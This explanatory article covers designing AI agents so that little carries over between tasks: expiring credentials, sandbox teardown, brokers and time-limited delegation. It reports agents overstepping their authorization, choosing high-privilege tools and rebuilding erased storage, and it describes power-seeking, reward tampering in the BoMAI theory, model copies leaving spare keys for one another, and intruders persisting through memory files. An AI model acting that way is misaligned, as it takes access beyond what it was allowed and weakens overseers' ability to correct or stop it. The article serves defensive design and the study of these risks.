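# Designed impermanence for AI agents: expiring credentials, sandbox teardown and time-limited delegation

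## What AI agents carry from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools over many steps. Besides returning answers as a chatbot does, it can edit files, run programs, rent computers and send messages, and some of these actions have effects that outlast the task. Designed impermanence is the practice of building agents so that little carries over from one task to the next. Their credentials and permissions expire, the computing environments they worked in are deleted, and their memory stays small.

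Most of the techniques come from ordinary computer security, but with agents they are also meant to limit accumulation. Some researchers worry that an agent, or a long series of agents, could accumulate access, resources, information or influence until people find it hard to correct or switch off. Letting less carry over from one task to the next should leave less to accumulate, but it is less settled how well this works and how much less useful it makes the agents.

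### A bug, a server and an email

Suppose that an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The job takes the agent twenty minutes. It finds the likely cause in the code, writes a correction and rents a cloud server to test it, because the fault appears only under heavy traffic. When the test passes, the agent emails the colleague who looks after payments to ask for a review.

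The agent's model reads and writes text, and it can run a command only by writing a request. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the work is done. Commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a mistake there does not damage the developer's own machine. Each outside service also requires a credential, which is data, such as a key, token or certificate, that proves what its holder may do. This agent needs separate credentials for the code repository, the cloud provider and the mail system.

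*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the agent literature, describes an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The model is only one of these four parts, and its ability determines very little by itself, since a weak model with broad credentials can do more damage than a highly capable one with none.

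The model keeps nothing between calls. *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the software calling the model must send the full conversation history with every request. By the time the agent writes its email, the harness may have resent the bug report dozens of times. Developers can also write the model's "earlier" replies themselves. An optional feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, conclude more generally that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone curates, summarises or appends its earlier outputs, and is not a property of the model.

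Training can change a model's weights, but ordinary use does not. Anything an agent carries from one task to the next must therefore be stored outside the model. This helps anyone who wants impermanence, because an engineer can identify where the information is stored and, at least in principle, delete it.

Deleting the sandbox may not erase everything an agent carries forward. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose first version kept everything in one container, a common kind of sandbox, so losing the container meant losing the session. The engineers then separated the sandbox, the harness and the session log. Now, if a container fails, the system can start another from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can continue its work because the log is stored outside both.

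### Six kinds of persistence

Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence, so they warn against inferring much from the phrase "long-term agent". All six can occur in a twenty-minute job.

| Kind | What lasts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The conversation, from one turn to the next | The bug report is still in the agent's context when it writes the email |
| Task | A job that can pause and resume | The colleague replies the next morning, and the agent picks up where it stopped |
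| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | A note that one of the payment tests fails at random |
| Skill | Procedures that worked before | A script that sets up the traffic test, ready for next time |
| Environmental | Changes in the world outside the agent's view | The corrected code, the email in the colleague's inbox, and the cloud server, which runs and costs money until someone stops it |
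| Authority | Credentials or permission to act | A cloud key that can still open servers a month later |

An agent can keep skills or memories without gaining any legitimate, recurring authority. Zhu and Cai give two examples: Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and builds up a library of working code, and *Generative Agents*, in which 25 simulated characters stored memories and used them to plan their days.

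An agent that works on a long task does not necessarily carry anything into the next one. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works for hours or days on one objective and then terminates from one whose state persists after the task ends and influences later activity. An agent that spends a week fixing a bug and then terminates is the first kind.

Authority differs from the other five kinds, especially memory, which people easily confuse with it. A memory affects what the agent proposes to do, while a credential affects what an outside service will accept. The note about the unreliable test has no effect until a harness gives it back to a model, which may ignore it. The cloud key may work for anyone who presents it, including a thief or another agent that finds it in a file, and wiping the agent's memory does not change what the key can do.

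Zhu and Cai call durable permission a qualitatively different risk from durable memory, and stress that permission stays in force as circumstances change. An agent that modifies a live system on a schedule may encounter changed policies, assumptions that no longer hold, and people no one had considered when the developer approved the action. They want such permission to have renewal conditions, a budget and a means of revocation (ending it before it expires). Permission that is still usable after its purpose has ended, such as the month-old cloud key, is residual authority.

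Memory and authority can overlap. A memory file may contain a password, or just a record that somebody once gave approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry state across tasks, warns that a lapsed permission can govern an action months later.

### How small leftovers add up

Suppose that an agent leaves a server running or a key active once in a hundred jobs. If these are never removed, about ten will have accumulated by the thousandth job, and the agent, its successor or an intruder can use them together. One key may give access to customer records and another may allow sending mail, a combination nobody approved. If everything ends with the task, the thousandth job starts from the same position as the first.

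The best evidence suggests that agents do have such a tendency, but a slight one. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made seven leading models administrators of a Linux system and set 2,800 tasks in all. Each run of ten tasks shared one conversation and one persistent container, so an agent could store something early and use it later. The researchers counted as power-seeking any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. For instance, an agent told to configure remote login would count if it also added its own key to the administrator's account.

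After correcting their automated judges against human annotations, Azarm and colleagues estimated a power-seeking rate of between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. The judges caught every case in which models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to missed cases. They read the result as reassuring, and for a single task it is. But an agent in regular use would do many more than ten tasks, and even a 1 percent rate matters if each instance has lasting effects.

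Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that memory, scheduled jobs and an institution's dependence on a service can keep a process running, and its effects accumulating, even if the process has no desire for self-preservation. They add that a long-running process may stay tightly constrained, while one brief action can have lasting consequences. An agent with permission to delete the shop's customer database could do so in seconds, so a one-hour limit on that permission would not prevent the loss.

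### Three routes to harm

An outsider who takes over an agent or steals its credentials gains the agent's access. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted service, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, and a thief who obtained them could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Its engineers thought the obvious fix, narrower tokens, relied on a guess about what Claude could not do with a limited token, and that such a guess was unreliable while the model keeps getting smarter. For many tools, the credentials are now in a vault, and a separate program fetches them and makes the call for the agent.

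An agent may also make mistakes. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents overstepped their authorization in 19.2 percent of delegated tasks. The figure comes from 6,864 runs, which covered four models, 286 tasks, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Benign pressures produced more overstepping than malicious injections did. Extra reasoning effort did not consistently change the rate, though asking the user before finishing could help. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) documents models that chose high-privilege tools when a weaker tool was sufficient, or switched to one after a temporary failure. Those tests ran in simulation, with tools that could each complete the task, so real deployments may differ.

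The remaining possibility is that the agent itself tries to keep what it has, perhaps because access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Azarm and colleagues looked for this behaviour and rarely found it. Their figures do not contradict the 19.2 percent, which counts any step outside the user's authorization under conditions that invite it, because they count only power-seeking. Together, the results suggest that most leftover access today comes from error, though this is an inference from two quite different test beds and could change as models change.

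NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, uses a slightly different grouping. It separates attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from harm by uncompromised models, which includes both exploiting loopholes in instructions and pursuing misaligned objectives in other ways. When setting expiry dates, it helps to separate error from intent, because an agent that left a key behind by mistake will not try to renew it, while one that is trying to keep its access can use the time before the deadline to arrange a replacement.

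### Least privilege, in scope and in time

Defenders apply the principle of least privilege to outsiders, errors and misbehaving agents alike. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored information in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) reproduces this wording from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons apply to agents almost unchanged. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone later asks who misused a privilege.

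*What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) argues that the principle of least privilege concerns how long someone keeps a permission as much as what the permission covers. People mostly read the principle as a rule about scope, such as which files, servers or mailbox someone can use. Badman and Kosinski write for IBM, which sells products for this purpose, but their example doesn't depend on those products. An administrator who uses a database a few times a month but has permanent permission can reconfigure it at any time. Permission that is usable whether or not a task needs it is called standing access. Just-in-time access begins when a task needs it and ends soon afterwards. The principle's 1975 wording arguably already covered time, because once a job is complete, no privileges are necessary to complete it.

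The cloud key shows how much the time limit matters. The agent needs the key for twenty minutes at most. If the key's lifetime (the time from issue to automatic end) is ninety days, it sits idle but usable for more than 99.9 percent of that period. Narrowing its scope would make it less dangerous but would not shorten the idle time. Researchers have begun to routinely consider scope and lifetime together. For example, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends tool access that is narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable.

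Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what the job will require. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the least set of privileges depends on the plan. For example, an agent that has to reproduce heavy traffic might plan to rent servers, which requires a cloud key. If it could reproduce the traffic inside its own sandbox, it would need no cloud key, so even a key limited to exactly what the rented-server plan needs would grant more than the job required. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first search the plans that are good enough for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within the permissions G that the user has already granted, or A(π) ⊆ G. The agent should ask for more permissions only if that search fails.

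Time limits also cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as emailing a colleague. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but does not by itself cancel a request that a service has already received and cannot recall information already delivered.

Engineers can still control much of what is in the table of persistence, using several practices. Short-lived credentials and time-limited delegation, which gives an agent authority for a fixed period, make the cloud key stop working without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Withdrawing permissions step by step ends the agent's right to open servers once the test has passed, even though the email has not yet been sent. Teardown destroys the sandbox with its files, processes and secrets, and expiry dates on cloud resources shut down the rented server. Limits on memory determine which notes and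 scripts the next job can use. Finally, someone has to check for anything that survived, such as a second key, a copied token or a scheduled job that nobody had listed.

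## Estimating how much accumulation expiry prevents

Before building anything, a team can use one multiplication to estimate how much accumulation expiry dates will prevent. When items enter and leave a system, the average number present equals their arrival rate times their average length of stay. John Little proved this relationship, known as Little's law, for queues in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) also applies it to shoppers in a supermarket and bottles in a wine cellar.

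Permissions arrive and leave too. If a grant is one permission issued for one task, then

G = λ × W

where G is the average number of live grants, λ is the number of grants issued per hour, and W is their mean lifetime in hours.

### Counting live permissions

Suppose the online shop's agents do 40 tasks a day and each task needs three grants, as the bug fix did. That makes 120 grants a day, or 5 an hour. If each grant lasts 90 days (2,160 hours), about 10,800 are live at any time, compared with an average of 5 if each lasts one hour.

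*Little's Law* (2026) gives a short proof in which each item, here a grant, is a horizontal bar running from its arrival to its departure. Adding up the lengths of the bars gives the total time that all the grants were live. Counting the bars that cross each moment and summing those counts over the whole period gives the same total, because both methods measure the same area. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives G, and dividing it by the number of grants gives W. G divided by W is therefore the number of grants per unit of time, which is λ.

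The argument doesn't require a steady flow. If all 40 tasks fall within an eight-hour working day, about 15 one-hour grants are live during the day and none at night, and the average is still 5. Little also shows that the law holds separately for each class of item and that the classes add up, which is useful because real systems mix lifetimes. Suppose 119 of each day's 120 grants last an hour and one lasts 90 days, perhaps because an old service cannot issue anything shorter. The one-hour grants contribute about 5 live grants on average, and the 90-day grants contribute 90. The team should deal with the 90-day grants before it trims the other lifetimes further.

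The estimate assumes that every grant runs for its full lifetime, nobody revokes one early, and services refuse expired credentials. It also assumes that the system has been running for at least one grant lifetime. With 90-day grants, the count starts at zero and climbs by 120 a day for three months before it levels off.

Grants may also overlap, and this matters more than the other assumptions. If every task asks for the same three permissions, the 10,800 live grants are thousands of copies of those three. Cutting the lifetime to an hour leaves far fewer credentials for an attacker to find, but it has much less effect on what the agents can do collectively. Each permission would have 1.67 live grants on average, and if tasks start at random times, at least one would be live about 81 percent of the time (1 − e^(−1.67)). Expiry does most for powerful permissions that agents seldom use. If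 one task every 90 days requires the right to delete customer records, a 90-day grant keeps that right available more or less permanently, while a one-hour grant makes it available about 0.05 percent of the time.

### When grants renew themselves

Many systems renew credentials automatically so that long jobs do not fail halfway. Suppose that a grant has a lifetime L and that, each time it is about to expire, renewal succeeds with probability r. The grant certainly lasts for one lifetime, lasts for a second with probability r, for a third with probability r², and so on. Its mean lifetime is therefore

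W = L × (1 + r + r² + …) = L / (1 − r)

With one-hour grants, issued at 5 an hour, this gives:

| Chance that a renewal succeeds | Mean lifetime | Live grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | 5,000 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Grows by 5 an hour |

A team with a one-hour grant lifetime in its settings may therefore have 500 live grants. If the renewal success rate were a little above 0.9995, the team would have as many live grants as it would if each lasted 90 days and was never renewed.

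The formula also shows that shortening the lifetime sometimes achieves nothing. Suppose renewal stops only when an administrator notices an idle grant, which takes 100 hours on average. If the team cuts the lifetime from one hour to six minutes, each grant comes up for renewal ten times as often, but the administrator is no more likely to notice it in any given hour. The chance of success at each renewal rises to 0.999, and grants still last 100 hours on average. For a shorter lifetime to help, each renewal has to include a check that can fail, such as whether the task is still open. With that check, a grant can outlive its task by at most one lifetime.

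*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes this kind of renewal. Every permission has a finite lifetime, which an agent passing it on may shorten but cannot extend. For long-running work, a controller delegates authority again at intervals and records each delegation. Tallam argues that short lifetimes limit how long an intruder can exploit a stolen permission. This is true if the intruder has only the permission, but one who can also trigger renewals can expect roughly another 100 hours at r = 0.99, however long the grant has already lasted.

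Using a single value of r for all grants is a simplification that probably overstates how much accumulation expiry prevents. Most grants might end on time while a few renew indefinitely because a forgotten script keeps renewing them. If 1 percent of the 120 daily grants renew indefinitely, they add about 438 permanent grants a year, and the total never levels off. All these rates are invented, but researchers have measured permissions building up in real coding agents.

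### What has no expiry date

An agent with a one-hour credential can take actions in that hour whose effects last for years. It can copy data, move money, open an account with an outside company or merge code into a live website. It may also gain people's trust. A colleague who has approved forty sensible requests from an agent may well read the next one less carefully, even after the original credential has expired.

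Forty tasks a day is 14,600 a year. If 1 percent of them leave one lasting asset each, 146 assets build up in a year and 438 in three years. Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour key does not change these totals, because opening an account takes only a few minutes. In Little's law, W (the average time an asset lasts) has no limit for these assets, so the stock keeps growing for as long as the agents work and never settles at an average.

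The figure of 146 counts assets to keep track of, and most of them may be harmless or what someone asked for. Merged code, for example, is usually the purpose of a coding task. But some assets can restore the access that expiry took away. An account with an outside company has its own password, and code that an agent merged into a live website runs with the website's permissions even after that agent's credentials expire.

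A team can reduce this stock by lowering the rate at which agents add to it, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent opens an account, or by removing assets later, as when someone closes the account or reverts the code. Only the first method works for copied data, because nobody can reliably recall a copy. Cutting live grants from 10,800 to 5 therefore reduces one kind of accumulation by more than 99.9 percent but does not reduce this stock, and a team that reports only that percentage will overstate what it has prevented.

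### Resets against a patient intruder

The leftovers described so far pile up by accident, but an intruder collects them on purpose, taking over one machine after another. Cryptographers have studied this problem since *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) described an adversary that moves through a network. Earlier work assumed that the adversary could corrupt only a fixed fraction of the machines over the system's whole life. The 1991 paper applied that limit to each moment instead, so the adversary might corrupt every machine over time.

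Their defence splits a secret into shares and gives one to each machine. Anyone with enough shares can reconstruct the secret, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. A patient intruder would eventually collect enough shares if they never changed, so the machines regularly replace them with new ones that encode the same secret. The secret is the value of a polynomial f at zero, and each share is the value of f at some other point. To replace the shares, the machines jointly generate a random polynomial f′ with f′(0) = 0 and add it to f. This changes every share but not the secret, and a share stolen before the change does not combine with one stolen after it.

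Suppose any three of five shares reveal the secret, and an intruder can compromise one machine a day. If the shares never change, the intruder has the secret on the third day, but if they are replaced daily, the intruder never has more than one usable share.

Ostrovsky and Yung prove that such a system can stay secure, provided that the adversary holds no more than a certain fraction of the machines at once. They need several conditions:

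- Recovery keeps pace with infection.
- A recovered machine restarts from software that the adversary could not alter.
- It draws fresh random numbers that the adversary cannot predict, even after seeing everything that was in its memory.
- Honest machines erase their old shares.

Destroying an agent's sandbox and starting another resembles this kind of restart, but the conditions suggest where the resemblance may fail. A new sandbox that loads notes written in the old one does not start clean. Agents can also undo the erasure themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt shared storage in the July 2026 incident. And if the problem is the model rather than an intruder, a restart does not remove it, because the same model runs again afterward.

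Resets also use resources, and Ostrovsky and Yung's model does not show how often to reset. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models that decision as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one asset, such as a key or a server. Either can seize it at any moment by taking a fixed penalty, and neither sees the other's moves until making one of their own. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

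A defender who resets a resource often enough can make attacking it pointless. If an attack costs the equivalent of k days of control, it is worthwhile only if the attacker then keeps control for more than k days. If the defender resets every d days, an attacker who knows the schedule can attack just after each reset and hold the resource for almost d days, so attacking is not worthwhile once d is less than k. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule will on average attack halfway between resets and hold the resource for d/2 days, so resetting every 2k days is enough. The defender benefits only if a reset costs less than an attack, which is why van Dijk and colleagues are optimistic about virtual machines, because they cost little to replace.

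*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with example prices. A company has 10,000 keys. An attacker can steal them all for $10,000 and earn $4 a year from each, so the theft takes three months to pay for itself. If the company changes every key slightly more often than every three months, a rational attacker gives up. Each change costs $1, so the company spends about $4 per key per year to avoid a loss of $200.

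Their example of email passwords is less encouraging. Under the common policy of a reset every 90 days, an attacker who works out the schedule can retake the account just after each reset and control it almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues recommend random intervals instead, but how much these help depends on the cost of an attack. They assume that control of an account is worth $2 a day and that a reset costs $17. If a stolen password costs $20, the defender should reset every 10 days on average, and the attacker's best response is not to attack. If it costs $4, frequent resets aren't worth the money. The defender's best average interval is then 289 days, and the attacker holds the account most of the time anyway.

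For an agent, the effect of resets therefore depends heavily on how much effort an intruder needs to get back in. If a malicious instruction sits in a memory file that every new sandbox loads, getting back in takes no effort, and resets will not drive the intruder away, however frequent they are. The game also rests on the assumption that control is worth more the longer it lasts. This assumption fails for a thief who needs only ten minutes to copy the customer database and has no reason to come back.

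### Bounded tasks in AI theory

Expiry limits what an agent can do, and according to an older theoretical argument, time limits might also affect what it has reason to do. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the general usefulness of access and continued operation depends on the goal being open-ended. Even an extremely capable system can have a task with limits on its duration, scope and use of resources. In his main example, machine translation, a system benefits from knowing about chemistry, history and sport, but its task ends when it has produced the translated text, and nothing it acquired afterwards would improve the result.

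Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services that people start on demand for particular tasks, rather than a single agent that exists continuously. He thought that optimizing a system hard for a bounded task could make it safer by making it less suited to other tasks, as a car built purely for racing is poorly suited to carrying passengers. This works best when the objective also penalizes resource use and side effects. He did not claim that the arrangement was inherently safe. Someone could combine services into an open-ended agent, and agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally from their interaction.

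Only some of the tasks given to today's agents have a clear end. Translating a page does, and so does fixing a bug, though the agent may rent a server along the way. Keeping a website running has no end, so an agent with that job would have a reason to acquire lasting access even if its credentials expired every hour.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) formalized this intuition as a theorem. Their hypothetical agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.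 It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so gaining power outside is useless to it.

But the agent has to learn how its world works and might get it slightly wrong. It could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored in memory, and then try to trick the operator into going out and arranging for someone to alter that number. Cohen and colleagues address this by penalizing any model of the world that needs a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. By their theorem, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with models in which outside power is useless.

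The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers, which makes the algorithm far too slow to run.
- Accurate models in which reward depends on tampering outside the room need more memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even then, the result holds only in the limit, after enough episodes. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before that point. The theory does suggest that an agent can still be capable when its episodes are bounded, since in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the human mentor it learns from.

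BoMAI is very different from the shop's coding agent, which sends emails and rents servers in the middle of its task, so in effect the door is open throughout. More importantly, BoMAI is indifferent to the future because of its objective, and expiring tokens and deleted sandboxes do not change an agent's objective. If training has given a model some aim that extends beyond the current task, a one-hour credential makes that aim harder to achieve but does not remove it. The theorem is therefore not evidence that expiry removes the motive to accumulate.

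### Many copies of one model

Ending each agent after its task may matter less than it seems if the next agent is a copy of the same model. Copies share weights, so they tend to make similar choices when given similar instructions. If one copy is inclined to leave a spare key in a certain place, another may be inclined to look there, even if the two never communicate. A thousand short-lived copies might then pursue the same goal almost as a single long-lived agent would.

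In a toy simulation in *Artificial Id*, behaviour built up even though each controller was short-lived, which gives the worry some support. Very simple controllers, with twenty parameters each, take turns steering a simulated body. When a controller's time runs out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers takes over the same body, which keeps its position and speed. Controllers last longer near food, so those that find it leave more copies. In one version of the experiment, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3 percent to between 68 and 86 percent over a hundred lifetimes, although no controller was programmed to seek food. This happened because successors inherited parameters from the survivors. Copies of a model with fixed weights do not change in that way, so the nearest equivalent for agents would be a team that keeps whichever prompts, scripts and notes have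 worked best.

Drexler considered the strongest form of the objection, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and collude without communicating. He agreed that collusion is easier when the systems are similar and few, when they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and when a scheme can succeed even if some participants refuse. But he argued that designers control these conditions. They can use different systems to propose answers and to criticize them, so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. They can also start each system without memory, give it only the information its task requires, and have it make one decision whose results the others mostly cannot see. He added that a system able to infer that it has copies would also infer that it has critics unlike itself and that colluding is risky.

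This argument is persuasive for systems that answer questions, which is the case Drexler had in mind, but weaker for a company that runs thousands of copies of one model in one code repository. Those copies are alike, they can see one another's work, and a spare key is useful even if only one copy in a hundred leaves one.

By Little's law, the average number of useful things the copies have in place equals the rate at which they leave them behind multiplied by how long each one lasts. A common aim may raise that rate, and it makes the things easier for a successor to find, but how long they last still depends on expiry and teardown. If one task in a thousand leaves a hidden key, the shop's agents will leave about 15 a year, but if keys last an hour, there will almost never be one for the next copy to find. The reply therefore holds for permissions but fails for assets that don't expire, such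 as an outside account or a few lines of merged code. For those, a team has to rely on review, and a reviewer that is another copy of the same model lacks the diversity on which Drexler's argument depends.

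## Issuing short-lived credentials and delegating for a limited time

The easiest way to let the shop's coding agent rent a server is to create a cloud key once, paste it into a configuration file and leave it there. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and products, cites figures suggesting that 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9 percent give agents their own identities. A shared key works until someone deletes it, and the service's records do not show which agent or task used it. The alternative is to issue a new credential for each task and let it expire.

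### From proof of identity to expiry

Before an agent can get a short-lived credential, its harness has to prove its own identity. If it does so with a stored password, it has only replaced one permanent secret with another.

Workload identity lets a workload (a running program, such as the container that holds the harness) identify itself without a stored password. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIRE, the software that implements it, inspects the program from outside, checking for instance which machine it is running on and which image it started from. If the details match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived signed identity document and replaces it automatically. Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature part of agent identity. The document proves only that a trusted process is running, not what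 the process will do next, so an agent that has just read a malicious web page gets the same document as before.

SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an outside company cannot inspect the machine where someone else's agent runs. Federation through OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard maintained by the foundation, gets around part of this problem. The platform that runs the agent signs a short statement identifying the job, such as "job 812 in the shop's checkout repository". The shop has already told its cloud provider to trust such statements from that platform, so the provider verifies the signature and issues a temporary credential. Nobody has to store a cloud key, but the shop does have to write the trust rule carefully, because a rule that accepts any job on the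 platform would also accept a stranger's.

An issuer, which the standards call an authorization server, then sets the token's scope, audience and lifetime. The scope is what the holder may do. The audience is the service that may accept the token, so a token for the cloud provider does not work on the mail system.

Scope is the hardest part of a credential to set for an agent, because the user asks for something in ordinary language and the issuer needs a list of permissions. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a prototype that draws up the list before the agent starts. A small text encoder maps the user's request and every available permission to points in the same mathematical space, and the prototype picks a limited number of the permissions nearest the request. In tests, the list included everything the request needed about 90 percent of the time, and the encoder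 took less than 20 milliseconds. The list also left out 99.5 percent of the unnecessary permissions that an agent with all of the user's permissions would have had. In the remaining tenth of cases, the agent would presumably lack something it needed. Giving it a broad token instead would remove much of the benefit.

A token can also grant more than the policy decision behind it allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both limits, but the issuer translates them into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks the token correctly and lets the agent write to anybody.

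Often the agent acts for a person who has already logged in. OAuth 2.0, the standard by which one program gets limited access to another on a user's behalf, has an extension for this case called token exchange. The harness sends the issuer the user's token and asks for a narrower one, which can identify both the developer who gave permission and the agent that will act. If the agent borrows the developer's login instead, the service cannot tell the two apart. South calls that impersonation and says agents often still work this way.

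The coding agent's token might specify the developer, the agent, the cloud provider as its audience, permission to start and stop one test server, and an end time of 12:05. On each request, the provider checks the issuer's signature, the audience, the scope and the clock, and it refuses the token after 12:05.

Access can last a little longer than the token that grants it. Many services accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, to allow for differences between computers' clocks. This hardly matters for a 60-minute token but can double the life of a 5-minute one. A service that checks the token only when a connection opens may also let a download continue after the token expires.

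None of this limits an agent that works in a web browser where the user is already logged in. South notes that such agents bypass the controls on programming interfaces. They can do whatever the user can do on the website for as long as the login lasts, which may be weeks.

### Making a stolen token useless

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A proof-of-possession token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and holders have to prove they have the matching private key, either by signing each request (a method called DPoP) or when opening the connection (mutual TLS). Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key. South notes that FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for banking and other high-risk services, requires tokens of this kind.

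If the private key is in the agent's sandbox, an intruder who controls the sandbox can use both the key and the token. Proof of possession therefore mainly stops people from using a token somewhere else. Protecting against an intruder inside the sandbox requires keeping the key outside it.

A broker is a separate program that holds the credentials and makes requests for the agent, as Anthropic's vault arrangement does. Zhou and Zhang describe two research brokers. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a description of one operation, and a custodian holding the credentials performs only an operation that matches that description.

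The difference between them matters when someone misleads the agent instead of stealing from it. An agent with broad permission to use a broker can still request the wrong operation, and the broker will carry it out. SUDP reduces this risk, but somebody has to approve each operation. A broker also holds many credentials in one place, so a break-in there could be much worse than one at any single sandbox.

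### A two-minute task

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why a batch of refunds failed. The work takes two minutes and requires a token that can read customer records. An intruder copies the token just as the agent finishes. The intruder can make ten requests a second, each returning up to 200 records. The shop has 300,000 customers.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Time left when the task ends | 58 minutes | 3 minutes |
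| Requests the intruder can make | 34,800 | 1,800 |
| Time left if the intruder finds the token 10 minutes later | 48 minutes | None |
| Time needed to copy every customer record | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average live tokens, at five tasks an hour | 5 | About 0.4 |

The shorter token cuts the leftover time by about 95 percent, but the intruder can still copy the whole customer database and have half a minute left. If the token allowed it, the intruder could also use those three minutes to make a lasting change. The shorter lifetime helps most when someone finds the token later, for example in a log file or an old message. Tokens probably often leak this way, but not always.

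To protect the database in those three minutes, the shop needs a narrower token. If the token covers only the customers in the failed batch, the intruder can read only their records. Limiting the token to 50 requests would also help, because even an intruder who used all 50 could copy no more than 10,000 records.

A token's lifetime should be a little longer than the task usually takes. If most refund investigations finish within four minutes and a few take half an hour, a five-minute token covers most of them, and the harness can renew it for the rest while the investigation is still open. Setting every token to 30 minutes to cover the slowest cases would leave most of them usable for 25 minutes or more after the work was done. For a long task with several stages, the team can issue a separate token for each stage. Teams won't want to make lifetimes too short, because work is interrupted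 when a renewal fails.

### Waiting for expiry or revoking early

The shop can revoke a token as soon as it notices a theft, but this stops the thief only if services check for revocation. Many tokens are self-contained, so a service can check them using only the issuer's public key and a clock. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it doesn't detect revocation, so the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

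A service can instead check the token with the issuer on every request. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but if the issuer fails, the service must either reject every request or accept tokens it cannot verify.

The delay matters more with agents because they work quickly. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates the exposure as V = v × TTL, where v is the number of operations per second and TTL is the token's lifetime. In the minute before a revoked token expires, a person making one request a second could make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000. Parakhin, who works for the identity company Okta, simulated four ways of ending access, with an agent performing 100 operations per time step and tokens that lasted 60 steps.

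| Method | Who must be reachable | What a revoked token still allows | Unauthorized operations in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Nobody | Anything in scope until it expires | 6,000 |
| Regular checks with the issuer | The issuer, at each check | Anything in scope until the next check | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice to every holder | Every holder, when revocation happens | Anything in scope until the notice arrives | 500 |
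| Limit of 50 operations | The issuer, when the allowance runs out | The rest of the allowance | 50 |

The last result holds because an agent that has used k of a token's n operations can perform at most n − k more after revocation, however fast it works. To continue, it has to ask the issuer for another token, and the issuer refuses. South also recommends operation limits, arguing that expiry by time alone suits fast agents poorly.

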